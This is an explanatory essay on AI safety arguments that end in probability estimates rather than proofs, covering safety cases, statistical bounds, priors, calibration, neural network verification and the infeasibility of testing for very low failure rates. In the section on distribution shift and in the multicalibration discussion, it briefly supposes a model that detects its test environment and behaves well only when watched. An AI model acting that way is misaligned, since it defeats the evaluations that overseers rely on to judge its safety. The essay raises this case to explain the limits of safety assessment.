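# AI Safety Arguments That End in an Estimate Rather Than a Proof

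## What is a safety argument, and how can it end short of proof?

A safety argument gives reasons to believe that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. In high-risk industries, engineers write it up as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "the model cannot perform this harmful task". Evidence consists of test results, data and other records that establish facts, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. For an AI model, that reasoning often ends in a probability of harm, because nobody can prove that harm will not happen.

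British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases for their designs after the 1957 accident at Windscale, and legislation made the practice compulsory in 1965 (Rushby, *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, 2015). Britain extended the approach to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. British nuclear inspectors still look for a "trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence" (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, 2022). American aviation rules set a standard of probability, requiring any failure that could prevent safe flight and landing to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of an aircraft type. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since added safety cases to their safety frameworks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*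 (2026), object that AI developers argue mostly from tests at the moment of release, while older industries also argue from decisions made throughout design. It is uncertain whether safety cases make systems safer, since Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases* (2020), found very little serious research on the question.

The engineers who developed these arguments knew that the arguments could not be proofs. Nobody can test every path through software of even moderate size, and knowledge of the system and its surroundings is always incomplete. So, Rushby explains, they settled for inductive arguments, in which the premises strongly support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. There is no agreed way to measure how strong that support is, though one attempt is to state it as a probability.

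### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 inputs, chosen independently and at random from the kinds of request users are likely to send. The model fails on none of them. The developer might hope to draw any of three conclusions.

The most ambitious safety argument is a proof that no input in a given set causes failure. A single bad input makes this claim false, however rare that input is. The 10,000 tests cannot establish it unless the set contains only those inputs and the model always responds to the same input in the same way. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) write in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that a test checks one input, whereas a proof covers every input in a specified region. To produce such a proof, the developer would have to analyse the network itself.

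A statistical bound makes a weaker claim, such as "with 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000". A bound is a number that the true risk does not exceed, either always or with a stated probability, if the listed assumptions hold. This one applies when a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, because a model with a higher failure rate would do that less than 5% of the time. A developer who applied the same rule to many models would therefore state too low a bound for at most 1 in 20 of them. One bad input does not refute the bound, which allows for some failures. The bound is false if the true rate is above 3 in 10,000, which can happen through bad luck in the sampling or because an assumption was wrong. For example, many of the tests may have been near-copies of each other, or the graders may have missed some failures.

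The developer could also give an estimate: "a reasoner starting from a uniform prior expects a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000". A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner holds before seeing the data, and a uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Updating the prior on the data gives the posterior. After 10,000 successes, the average failure rate under the posterior is 1 in 10,002.

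This estimate describes what a particular reasoner should believe, and it is hard to refute. The true rate could be zero or 4 in 10,000 without the reasoner having made a mistake. But the prior can be wrong. Another reasoner might start with a 50% probability that the model never fails and spread the other 50% uniformly over the possible failure rates. After the same 10,000 tests, that reasoner would expect a failure rate of about 1 in 100 million. The model and the evidence are the same in both cases, so anyone who relies on either figure needs a reason to trust the prior behind it.

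*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes all three endings in its proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. A guarantee may be a formal proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of breaking a safety specification. Where neither is available, the paper also accepts an estimate of such a bound, provided that the estimate converges as the estimator uses more computation. However, convergence in the limit does not establish how large the error is after the amount of computation that a developer can run.

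### Chance, ignorance and changed conditions

An estimator is any statistical, analytic or learned procedure that outputs a probability of harm or failure. Its output usually mixes chance in the world (aleatory uncertainty) with ignorance about the world (epistemic uncertainty). *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) illustrates aleatory uncertainty with the number of sensors that fail during a mission, and epistemic uncertainty with whether the evidence for some property is conclusive.

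We don't know the failure rate of the model with 10,000 clean tests, and even if we did, chance would determine whether the next request triggers a failure. The difference between these two kinds of uncertainty hardly matters for a single request, but it matters a good deal for a million. Someone who knew that the rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 would expect about 100 failures in a million requests and would be very surprised by 150. Someone with the uniform prior would also expect about 100 on average, but should be prepared for anywhere from roughly 5 to 300. More testing would narrow that range.

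One way to judge an estimator is by its record. An estimator is calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns probability *p*, the event happens in a fraction *p* of them. For example, if a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of many days, it rains on about a tenth of them. Calibration is a property of a set of cases, so it does not establish how much to trust the estimate for any one case. It is also slow to check for rare events, because a meaningful check of a 1 in 10,000 forecast requires tens of thousands of cases.

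Records and test results come from particular conditions, and conditions change. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or conditions a system was assessed on and those it encounters in use. Dalrymple and colleagues consider an autonomous car that drives a million miles without the test driver stepping in, and conclude that its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles in the same operating domain. Even if conditions stay the same, this is fairly weak evidence, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still complete such a run 37% of the time. Human drivers may also become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, which would expose the car to conditions the test didn't cover.

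A harder case is a model that recognises features unique to the test environment and behaves well only when it finds them. Further tests in that environment would not expose it. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that distribution shift will occur, partly because using powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

### Probability inside the claim and attached to it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two places where a probability can enter a safety case. In what they call internal assessment, the probability is part of the claim, as in "the probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 10,000". Some nuclear systems have top claims of this type, and the argument then carries probabilities up from the evidence to the top claim. In external assessment, the claim is unconditional, such as "the system is correct", and the assessors attach a probability to it, as in "we are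 95% sure that the system is correct". The 95% is a subjective judgement about whether the claim is true, not a measured frequency.

A single safety case can put a number on both the system's reliability and the strength of the case for it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for the method that Bloomfield and Rushby use, gives the example of "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines". Three nines means 99.9% reliability, and the 95% describes how good the case for it is.

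A system's chance of failure is easily confused with assessors' doubt about whether it can fail, and the difference matters in practice. If a system has a 1% chance of failure at each use, a thousand uses will produce about ten failures, and only changing the system or its surroundings will reduce that number. If assessors are 99% sure that a system never fails, a thousand uses will most likely produce no failures, but there is a 1% chance that the assessors missed something, which might cause a failure every time. Further investigation can reduce this doubt without changing the system. A reader told that a system is "99% safe" can't tell which situation applies.

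The 10,000 tests support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the model's failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000. The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound over many uses, not the probability that this particular bound is correct. Working out that probability requires a prior. A uniform prior also gives about 95%, but another prior could give a quite different figure.

Numbers can mislead even when everyone understands what they refer to. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had serious qualitative worries about the O-ring seals at low temperatures, while managers relied on quantitative estimates that Bloomfield and Rushby judge to have understated epistemic uncertainty. Words are not obviously safer, since according to the same report, planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend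 checking an argument's logic and looking for reasons to doubt it before calculating confidence in its conclusion.

### Why proofs are rare for large networks

A proof would avoid most of this, at least for the claim it covers. Verifying a neural network means showing that every input in a stated set produces an output with a stated property. In the dominant method, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe, the verifier takes a range of inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain every resulting output. If everything in that range has the stated property, the property holds for all of those inputs.

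The ranges grow too wide. Suppose two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, one layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next layer adds those two results. The answer is always twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2. Simple interval arithmetic treats the sum and the difference as unrelated and gives −4 to 4. Better methods track such dependencies. If the range is still too wide, the verifier splits the input region into pieces and tries again on each. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially. Verification is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, a common and simple type of artificial neuron, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

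*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows the scale of the networks that verification tools are tested on in an annual contest. The largest has 138 million parameters and classifies images. The vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them. Many of the properties to be verified are local, for example that an image keeps its label when no pixel value changes by more than a tiny amount. The winning tool had 1,000 seconds for each task on one set of image classifiers trained to be verifiable, and it still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks.

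Language models are also hard to verify because they have so many possible inputs. The number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 sequences of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that if a sound verifier can only query the model, the number of queries it needs in the worst case is proportional to the size of the input set. Verification becomes practical only when the set has a structure that the verifier can exploit. Researchers have therefore pursued more limited goals. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) aims to check narrow claims about small circuits inside a model and explicitly does not attempt end-to-end verification of language models. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), methods that derive proofs from an understanding of a network's internals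 still operate on small models.

AI has made proofs much easier to write. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, reports a sharp improvement with the frontier models of late 2025. A conventional proof checker can reject these models' mistakes, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. This helps with ordinary software, where labour was a large part of the obstacle to verification. The verified operating-system kernel seL4, for example, has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof. Donaldson doubts that AI fundamentally changes the limits on automatic verification, because a language model cannot make a system's state space smaller.

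A checker also cannot detect that a specification is wrong. Donaldson's current project aims to prove that the software serving a language model computes exactly the function that the model's weights define. That target is demanding but clear, and reaching it would not show that the function's outputs are harmless. To prove harmlessness in an open setting, a developer would need formal definitions of harm and causation, along with a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts. Dalrymple and colleagues, who favour this approach, concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general.

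Every proof is therefore relative to a model and a specification. In one of the contest's benchmarks, small text classifiers should give the same answer when a sentence is reworded. Its designers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted them to points in a 30-dimensional space, and drew the smallest box containing them. A successful proof covers every point in the box, but a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside it. Many verifiers also model the network with exact real numbers, while computers run it in finite-precision arithmetic. The verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the thirteen tools in the contest gave at least one wrong answer or omitted a required counterexample, although the winner did so only once.

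### The gap between estimated and true risk

Let *e* stand for the estimated risk, the probability of harm that the estimator reports. Let *r* stand for the true risk, the probability of harm for the actual system under the conditions that it will actually meet. The gap is *r* − *e*. If a regulator tolerates a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the estimate is 1 in 10,000, the system is acceptable as long as the gap is no more than 9 in 10,000. With a larger gap, the estimator predicts safety and the system is not safe. The gap has several possible sources:

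- The distribution may be wrong, because users send inputs of a kind that the tests rarely or never included.
- The model may be wrong, in that the prior, the assumption of independence or the description of the outside world does not fit the facts.
- There may be approximation error, where the estimator computes only roughly the number that its own assumptions imply.
- There may be selection against the estimator, since a developer, a training process or an attacker that searches for cases with a low *e* will also find cases where *e* is too low.
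- The argument may be flawed, so that a correct calculation answers some other question than whether the system is safe.

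## What does a calibrated estimate say about one system?

A regulator who has to decide about one system would like the gap between its estimated and true risk to be small. The usual check on an estimator is calibration. Let *H* equal 1 if a system causes serious harm and 0 if it does not. With *e* again standing for the estimated risk, the estimator is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p* that it outputs,

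E[*H* | *e* = *p*] = *p*.

The left-hand side is the average of *H* over systems with estimated risk *p*, and the condition constrains only that average. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) defines calibration relative to a distribution of cases, so an estimator can be calibrated for one population and not for another.

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 systems to review, and 10 of them will cause serious harm if released. An estimator that assigns every system a 1% risk is perfectly calibrated, because 1% of the systems are dangerous, but it does not identify which ones. Its estimate for each dangerous system is 99 percentage points too low, because the true risk is 100%.

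Suppose a different estimator looks for a warning sign and finds it in 20 systems, including all 10 dangerous ones. It assigns 50% to those 20 and 0% to the other 980, and it is also perfectly calibrated. A system with the warning sign therefore has a risk of 1% on one calibrated estimate and 50% on the other. Gopalan and Hu note the same thing can happen with weather forecasts. One calibrated forecaster may give a 60% chance of rain and another 30% for the same day, because each number is an average over a different set of days.

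Calibration is still useful because it makes predicted totals accurate. Gopalan and Hu give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, with a loss of 0.1 for carrying it on a dry day and 0.9 for being without it in the rain. Someone who knew the true probabilities should carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone with only a calibrated forecast should follow the same rule, and their average loss will match what the forecast implies. Likewise, a regulator who approves every system with an estimated risk below 2% can predict how many approved systems will cause harm. The regulator would approve all 1,000 systems using the flat 1% estimate and correctly expect 10 to cause harm, or approve 980 using the warning-sign estimator and correctly expect none to.

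### Resolution and the Brier score

The warning-sign estimator is better because it has resolution, which is the ability to tell cases apart. A common measure that covers both properties is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower scores are better. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use a decomposition of it that Murphy published in 1973:

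Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared difference between each estimate and the frequency of harm among the cases that received it. Despite the name, lower is better, and a calibrated estimator has a reliability of 0. Resolution is the average squared difference between those frequencies and the overall rate of harm. Uncertainty is the overall rate times one minus that rate, and no estimator can change it. For the 1,000 systems, it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

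| Estimator | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every system | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| 50% for the 20 with the warning sign, 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.0049 | 0.0050 |
| 90% for the dangerous systems, 20% for the safe ones | 0.0397 | 0.0099 | 0.0397 |
| 0% for every system | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0100 |

The estimator that outputs 90% and 20% separates dangerous systems from safe ones perfectly, but it has the worst score. Someone with enough resolved cases could fix it by reading "20%" as 0% and "90%" as 100%. Relabelling can't help the flat 1% estimator, because its output contains no information about individual systems. The last row is more worrying, because it shows that the Brier score barely penalises an estimator for ignoring rare harm. An estimator that always reports zero risk scores only 0.0001 worse than the calibrated 1% estimator.

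The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose a forecaster believes *q* and reports *p*. The expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) and is smallest when *p* = *q*. The absolute difference between report and outcome is not a proper rule, because a forecaster who believes any *q* below one half does best to report 0, and so would report 0 for every rare harm. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is strictly proper. It suits rare harms better than the Brier score in one respect, because the penalty is infinite if an event occurs after an estimate of 0%.

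Scores are good for comparing estimators on the same cases but less good for showing whether any of them is adequate. As Gopalan and Hu explain, a poor score alone does not show whether the estimator is bad or the outcomes were unpredictable.

### Which cases does a new model belong with?

The example assumed 1,000 comparable systems. A new AI model has few predecessors, and they may differ from it in ways that affect the risk. The frequency of harm depends on which group of cases the assessor compares the new model with, which is known as the reference-class problem. Suppose 3 of 300 earlier language models caused serious harm, 2 of the 20 able to work alone for days did so, and nobody has yet released a model as capable as the new one. The assessor could defend a risk of 1% based on all 300 models, 10% based on the 20, or could say that there is no record for models this capable.

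A narrower reference class resembles the new model more closely but contains fewer cases. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) points out that we can read a prediction as a frequency when we describe each case coarsely, such as by a patient's age and the shape of a tumour. If the description includes the patient's whole genome, each patient is unique and there is no such frequency. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers an earlier proposal to define the true chance of rain as the frequency of rain on days identical in all relevant respects. Dawid doubted that forecasters would agree on which days those were.

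*The calibration question* (1984) argues that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to the probability of any particular event. That seems too strong if the new case resembles the old ones. But an estimate based on those frequencies then depends on the resemblance, which a safety case should defend explicitly.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) encountered this problem in *Scalable Delphi*, where they used panels of language models, each playing a different expert, to estimate AI agents' success rates on cybersecurity tasks. For each estimate, they hid one result and showed the panel the others. On three benchmarks, the estimates of two frontier models were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average and were well calibrated overall. On one of the benchmarks, the largest deviation came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel was shown. A regulator assessing a new frontier model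 will often also have to estimate the performance of a system that is more capable than any it has results for.

The panels' estimates also depended on having the names of the agents and benchmarks. When the researchers withheld those names, the correlation between estimates and results fell from above 0.9 to −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. Lorenz and Fritz want to use such panels for risks that nobody can observe directly, such as the chance that an attacker with given skills breaks into a given target. They treat calibration on similar, checkable questions as necessary for trusting those estimates. It is not sufficient, because the checkable questions may differ from the real one in some way that matters.

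### Calibration within many groups

One response to the reference-class problem is to require calibration in many classes at once, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. The assessor first chooses groups, which may overlap, and a computer must be able to tell from the data on a case whether it belongs to each group. An estimator is multicalibrated to within α if, in every group, the frequency of the event among cases with a given estimate is within about α of that estimate.

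Suppose 100 of the 1,000 systems can run code without supervision, and 8 of the 10 dangerous systems are among them. The flat 1% estimate is far too low for this group, where the risk is 8%. An estimator that assigns 8% to these systems and about 0.2% to the other 900 is calibrated in both groups. If the assessor adds groups for each developer and each training method, the estimates have to be calibrated within those groups too.

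The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues starts with any estimator and searches for a group and an output value where estimate and frequency disagree. It corrects the estimates for those cases and searches again, until it finds no disagreement larger than α. The number of resolved cases needed for their guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is also proportional to 1/(α^5.5 γ^1.5), where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Halving α multiplies the number of cases needed by about 45, and halving γ multiplies it by nearly 3.

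Multicalibration gives decision-makers the umbrella guarantee for every listed group, so someone who reviews only systems that run code unsupervised can act on the estimates without adjusting them. Gopalan and Hu add that if the collection of groups is rich enough, the estimates also serve many decision-makers with different costs about as well as the best estimator in a benchmark class. These guarantees don't cover groups that are too small or that the assessor did not list. They also fail when the data do not identify the relevant group. For example, if dangerous systems differ from safe ones only in how they behave when nobody is testing them, and no recorded feature reflects this, the assessor cannot define a group that separates them.

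Dwork and colleagues propose a more general standard, which compares the real record of cases and outcomes with a simulated one. The simulation decides each outcome by tossing a coin weighted by the estimate, so a system with an estimated risk of 8% causes harm in the simulation with probability 8%. The estimator satisfies outcome indistinguishability if no auditor in a specified class can tell real entries from simulated ones with more than some small advantage ε. The standard becomes more demanding as auditors get more access. They may see only the case and the outcome, see the estimate as well, query the estimator on cases they choose, or read its code. If they see the estimates but cannot make queries, the standard is essentially equivalent to multicalibration.

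Such an estimator gives a decision-maker a model of the world that none of those auditors can refute by observation, but the model can still be wrong. Suppose half of all systems are certain to cause harm, the other half are certain not to, and no feasible computation can tell them apart. An estimate of 50% for every system passes every feasible audit, although no system has a true risk of 50%. Dwork and colleagues also show that, under plausible assumptions about computational difficulty, auditors who can query a predictor can run much stronger tests than auditors who see only its past predictions. They therefore argue that auditors of risk predictors should have at least query access.

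### Can anyone know that an estimator is calibrated?

An assessor's expectation of being calibrated is not evidence that the assessor is calibrated. Dawid considered a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day, learns the outcome, and updates. He assumed only that the forecaster is coherent, meaning that the probabilities obey the laws of probability theory. He proved that the forecaster must be certain that the frequency of rain over any infinite set of days will approach the average forecast for those days, provided that each day is included or excluded before its weather is known. The set could be all the days with a forecast near 30%, for example.

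The theorem applies to bad forecasters as well as good ones. In a comment published with the paper, Kadane gave the example of a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent, and so expects to be perfectly calibrated.

Suppose the maximum temperature has been above the forecaster's median on 80% of days for many years. An outsider would conclude that the forecasts are too low, but Dawid pointed out that a coherent forecaster has to attribute the record to luck, because the prior gives miscalibration zero probability. He found this troubling and thought the forecaster should revise or abandon the prior, as users of a diagnostic program would if its predictions kept failing, though he accepted that doing so is incoherent. Kadane replied that a complete prior already includes a response to every possible run of data, and that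 no finite run determines a long-run frequency.

These results assume that the forecaster learns each outcome. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a coherent assessor without this feedback expects to be calibrated only under a further condition. Assessors of AI risk often lack this feedback, because if a developer withholds a model, nobody finds out what it would have done.

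Dawid described a case in which a Bayesian forecaster will be calibrated in the long run. The forecaster's set of possible processes includes the true one, the prior gives weight to every process in the set, and the data eventually identify the true one. Calibration here depends on the assumption that the true process was in the set.

Dawid left open whether some prior could be calibrated no matter what happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none can. For any fixed forecasting rule, the counterexample is weather that depends on the forecast. It rains with probability *x* + ½ after a forecast *x* of one half or less, and with probability 1 − *x* after a higher forecast. So it rains on 60% of the days with a 10% forecast and on 20% of the days with an 80% forecast, and calibration fails at every value. Real weather doesn't depend on forecasts in this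 way, but AI developers do respond to risk estimates.

A forecaster can avoid this problem by randomising. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a suitable random choice of forecasts brings stated probabilities and actual frequencies as close together as one likes, whatever the sequence of outcomes. A later proof, set out in *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. If the opponent had to announce a strategy, the forecaster could calculate each day's chance of rain, round it to one of a fixed list of values, and be almost calibrated. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that a single randomised strategy does as well against every opponent without any announcement, so the forecaster doesn't need to know anything about weather.

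Other tests have the same weakness. The 2011 paper describes a theorem by Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of periods. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass such a test at least 95% of the time, for example, then some randomised method can also pass it at least 95% of the time on every sequence, without any knowledge of the process. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that an estimator captures what makes systems dangerous. Comparing forecasters is more informative. Foster and Vohra cite a test that can distinguish an informed forecaster from an uninformed one when both predict the same events. If neither is informed, though, a comparison may still pick one as knowing the truth.

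### Checking a risk of one in a million

Suppose an estimator assigns a one-in-a-million risk of harm to each of many independent cases. Ten thousand resolved cases provide very little evidence about whether the estimate is right. The chance that none of them involves harm is 99% if the estimate is right, 90% if the true risk is ten times higher, and 37% if it is a hundred times higher.

Three million cases without harm would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of harm is no more than one in a million. However, if the rate is exactly one in a million, there is only a 5% chance of seeing no harm in three million cases, so an accurate estimator would usually fail this check. A fairer check uses about ten million cases and rejects the estimate if 16 or more involve harm. If the true rate is one in a million, about 10 cases will involve harm, and the chance of 16 or more is just under 5%.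 If the true rate is two in a million, that chance is about 84%. Measuring the rate to within about 20% requires around 100 harmful cases, which means running about 100 million cases if the rate is one in a million.

Nobody has ten million AI models to compare. A single model may receive ten million requests, but its responses all depend on the same weights, including any flaws in them, so they are not independent evidence about other models. Checking calibration also requires someone to let the harms happen and record them.

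Checking the calibration of ordinary probabilities also takes more cases than one might expect. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) includes a calibration curve fitted to 178 resolved contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market. If the prices were calibrated, they would have implied 60 events among the 160 contracts in the bins at or below 55%, but 50 occurred. This fits a well-documented bias in which contracts on unlikely outcomes are overpriced, but the paper concludes that 178 contracts are too few to establish the bias.

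### How well calibrated are language models?

Language models now do very well at ordinary forecasting. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The comparison extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, mostly those with short horizons. In a direct contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The margin was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

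In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says the next task is to learn how forecasting success declines on less traditional questions. The risk of catastrophe from a new model is one such question, and forecasting contests contain too few questions to check such small probabilities.

Accurate models can also differ a good deal in calibration. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were almost equally accurate, but the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 0.110 for Claude and 0.058 for GPT. Looking up information reduced the gap for seven of the eight models tested. But extended deliberation can raise a model's confidence without adding evidence, according to prediction-market findings cited in the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026).

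The direction of the error varies with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three language models on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and all three tended to overstate how likely events were. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only 9, or about 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The estimates were still informative, since the model resolved 3 of the 8 conjectures it rated between 80% and 89%, but only 2 of the 42 it rated between 50% and 59%.

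Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, found the opposite error. They showed models the results of related experiments and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the true one higher about three times in four. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than always answering 50% would achieve. Their probabilities were too low overall, so a correction learned from the conjectures would have made these estimates worse.

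Training can reduce such errors. When Igoe and colleagues trained a smaller open model using proper scoring rules, both its calibration and its ranking improved substantially. They then trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. Calibration carried over to the third, but the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. The calibration result may also make the method look better than it is, because the researchers had made exactly half of the hypotheses true in all three areas. An assessor who moves from familiar AI systems to a new kind cannot be sure that the base rate of harm will stay the same.

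## What do testing and probabilistic verification establish?

An assessor who tests the system itself doesn't need to find comparable systems, but does need to make assumptions about the tests. Suppose a model fails each independent test with probability *p*. It then passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

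*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 10,000 tests it gives the bound of 3 in 10,000 from the earlier example. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% changes the bound to about 6.9/*n*, so reaching the same failure rate takes only 2.3 times as many tests. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

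The same reasoning works when some tests fail. The upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of *k* or fewer failures in *n* tests is 5%. Clopper and Pearson published the resulting interval in 1934. For 10,000 tests, the limit is about 4.7 in 10,000 after one failure, 7.8 after three and 17 after ten. A two-sided 95% interval also has a lower limit and allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit after no failures is about 3.7/*n*. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval for automatic braking because the interval's chance of containing the true rate is never below the stated confidence level.

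This guarantee holds whatever the true failure rate is, as long as the tests are independent and come from the conditions of use, and the grader recognises every failure. Assessors usually have to estimate how closely these assumptions hold. If they estimate that an automatic grader catches only half of all failures, the bound after 10,000 clean tests rises from 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. If the tests are 100 prompts reworded 100 times each, and the model treats all rewordings of a prompt alike, there are effectively only 100 tests and the bound is 3%.

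The bound also assumes that the developer did not pick the best of several results. A model that fails on average 3 times in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. If a developer tests 14 such models, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is better than even.

### The chance of surviving further use

A Bayesian can calculate something closer to what a regulator wants to know, which is how likely the model is to get through its future use without a failure. With a uniform prior, the probability of passing the next *m* trials after *n* successes is

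(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

When *m* equals *n*, this is about one half, so a model that has passed 10,000 tests has only about an even chance of passing another 10,000. Its chance of completing ten million uses without a failure is 10,001 in 10,010,001, or about one in a thousand.

The second figure comes mostly from the prior. A model has a good chance of surviving ten million uses only if its failure rate is below about 1 in 10 million, and 10,000 tests can barely distinguish that rate from 1 in a million. The reasoner in the earlier example started with a 50% probability that the model never fails and spread the rest uniformly over the possible failure rates. After the same tests, that reasoner would put the chance of surviving ten million uses at 99.99%.

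### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) starts from the requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at one per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

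They assumed a constant failure rate and a prior meant to represent complete ignorance. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is then *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). For a 50% chance of surviving a billion hours, the assessor must already have seen a billion hours of failure-free operation. Prior knowledge can replace testing, but nearly all the confidence must then come from that knowledge. Under one simple form of their prior, each hour of failure-free testing adds one hour to the median time to failure. An assessor who wants a median of a million hours and can test for only 1,000 must therefore already believe, before testing, that the median is 999,000 hours.

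Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion with classical statistics. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

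One way around the problem, which both papers consider, is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns when they analysed test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and the remaining ones take longer to find because they rarely cause failures. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging records of six programs to the required reliability. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. A fix can also introduce a new fault that only more testing would reveal.

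Redundancy is another way to support a claim of a very low failure rate. If two separately written programs each fail with probability 1 in 100,000 per hour, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But to confirm independence by testing, an assessor has to count joint failures, which are too rare to observe. Independence is also unlikely. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too.

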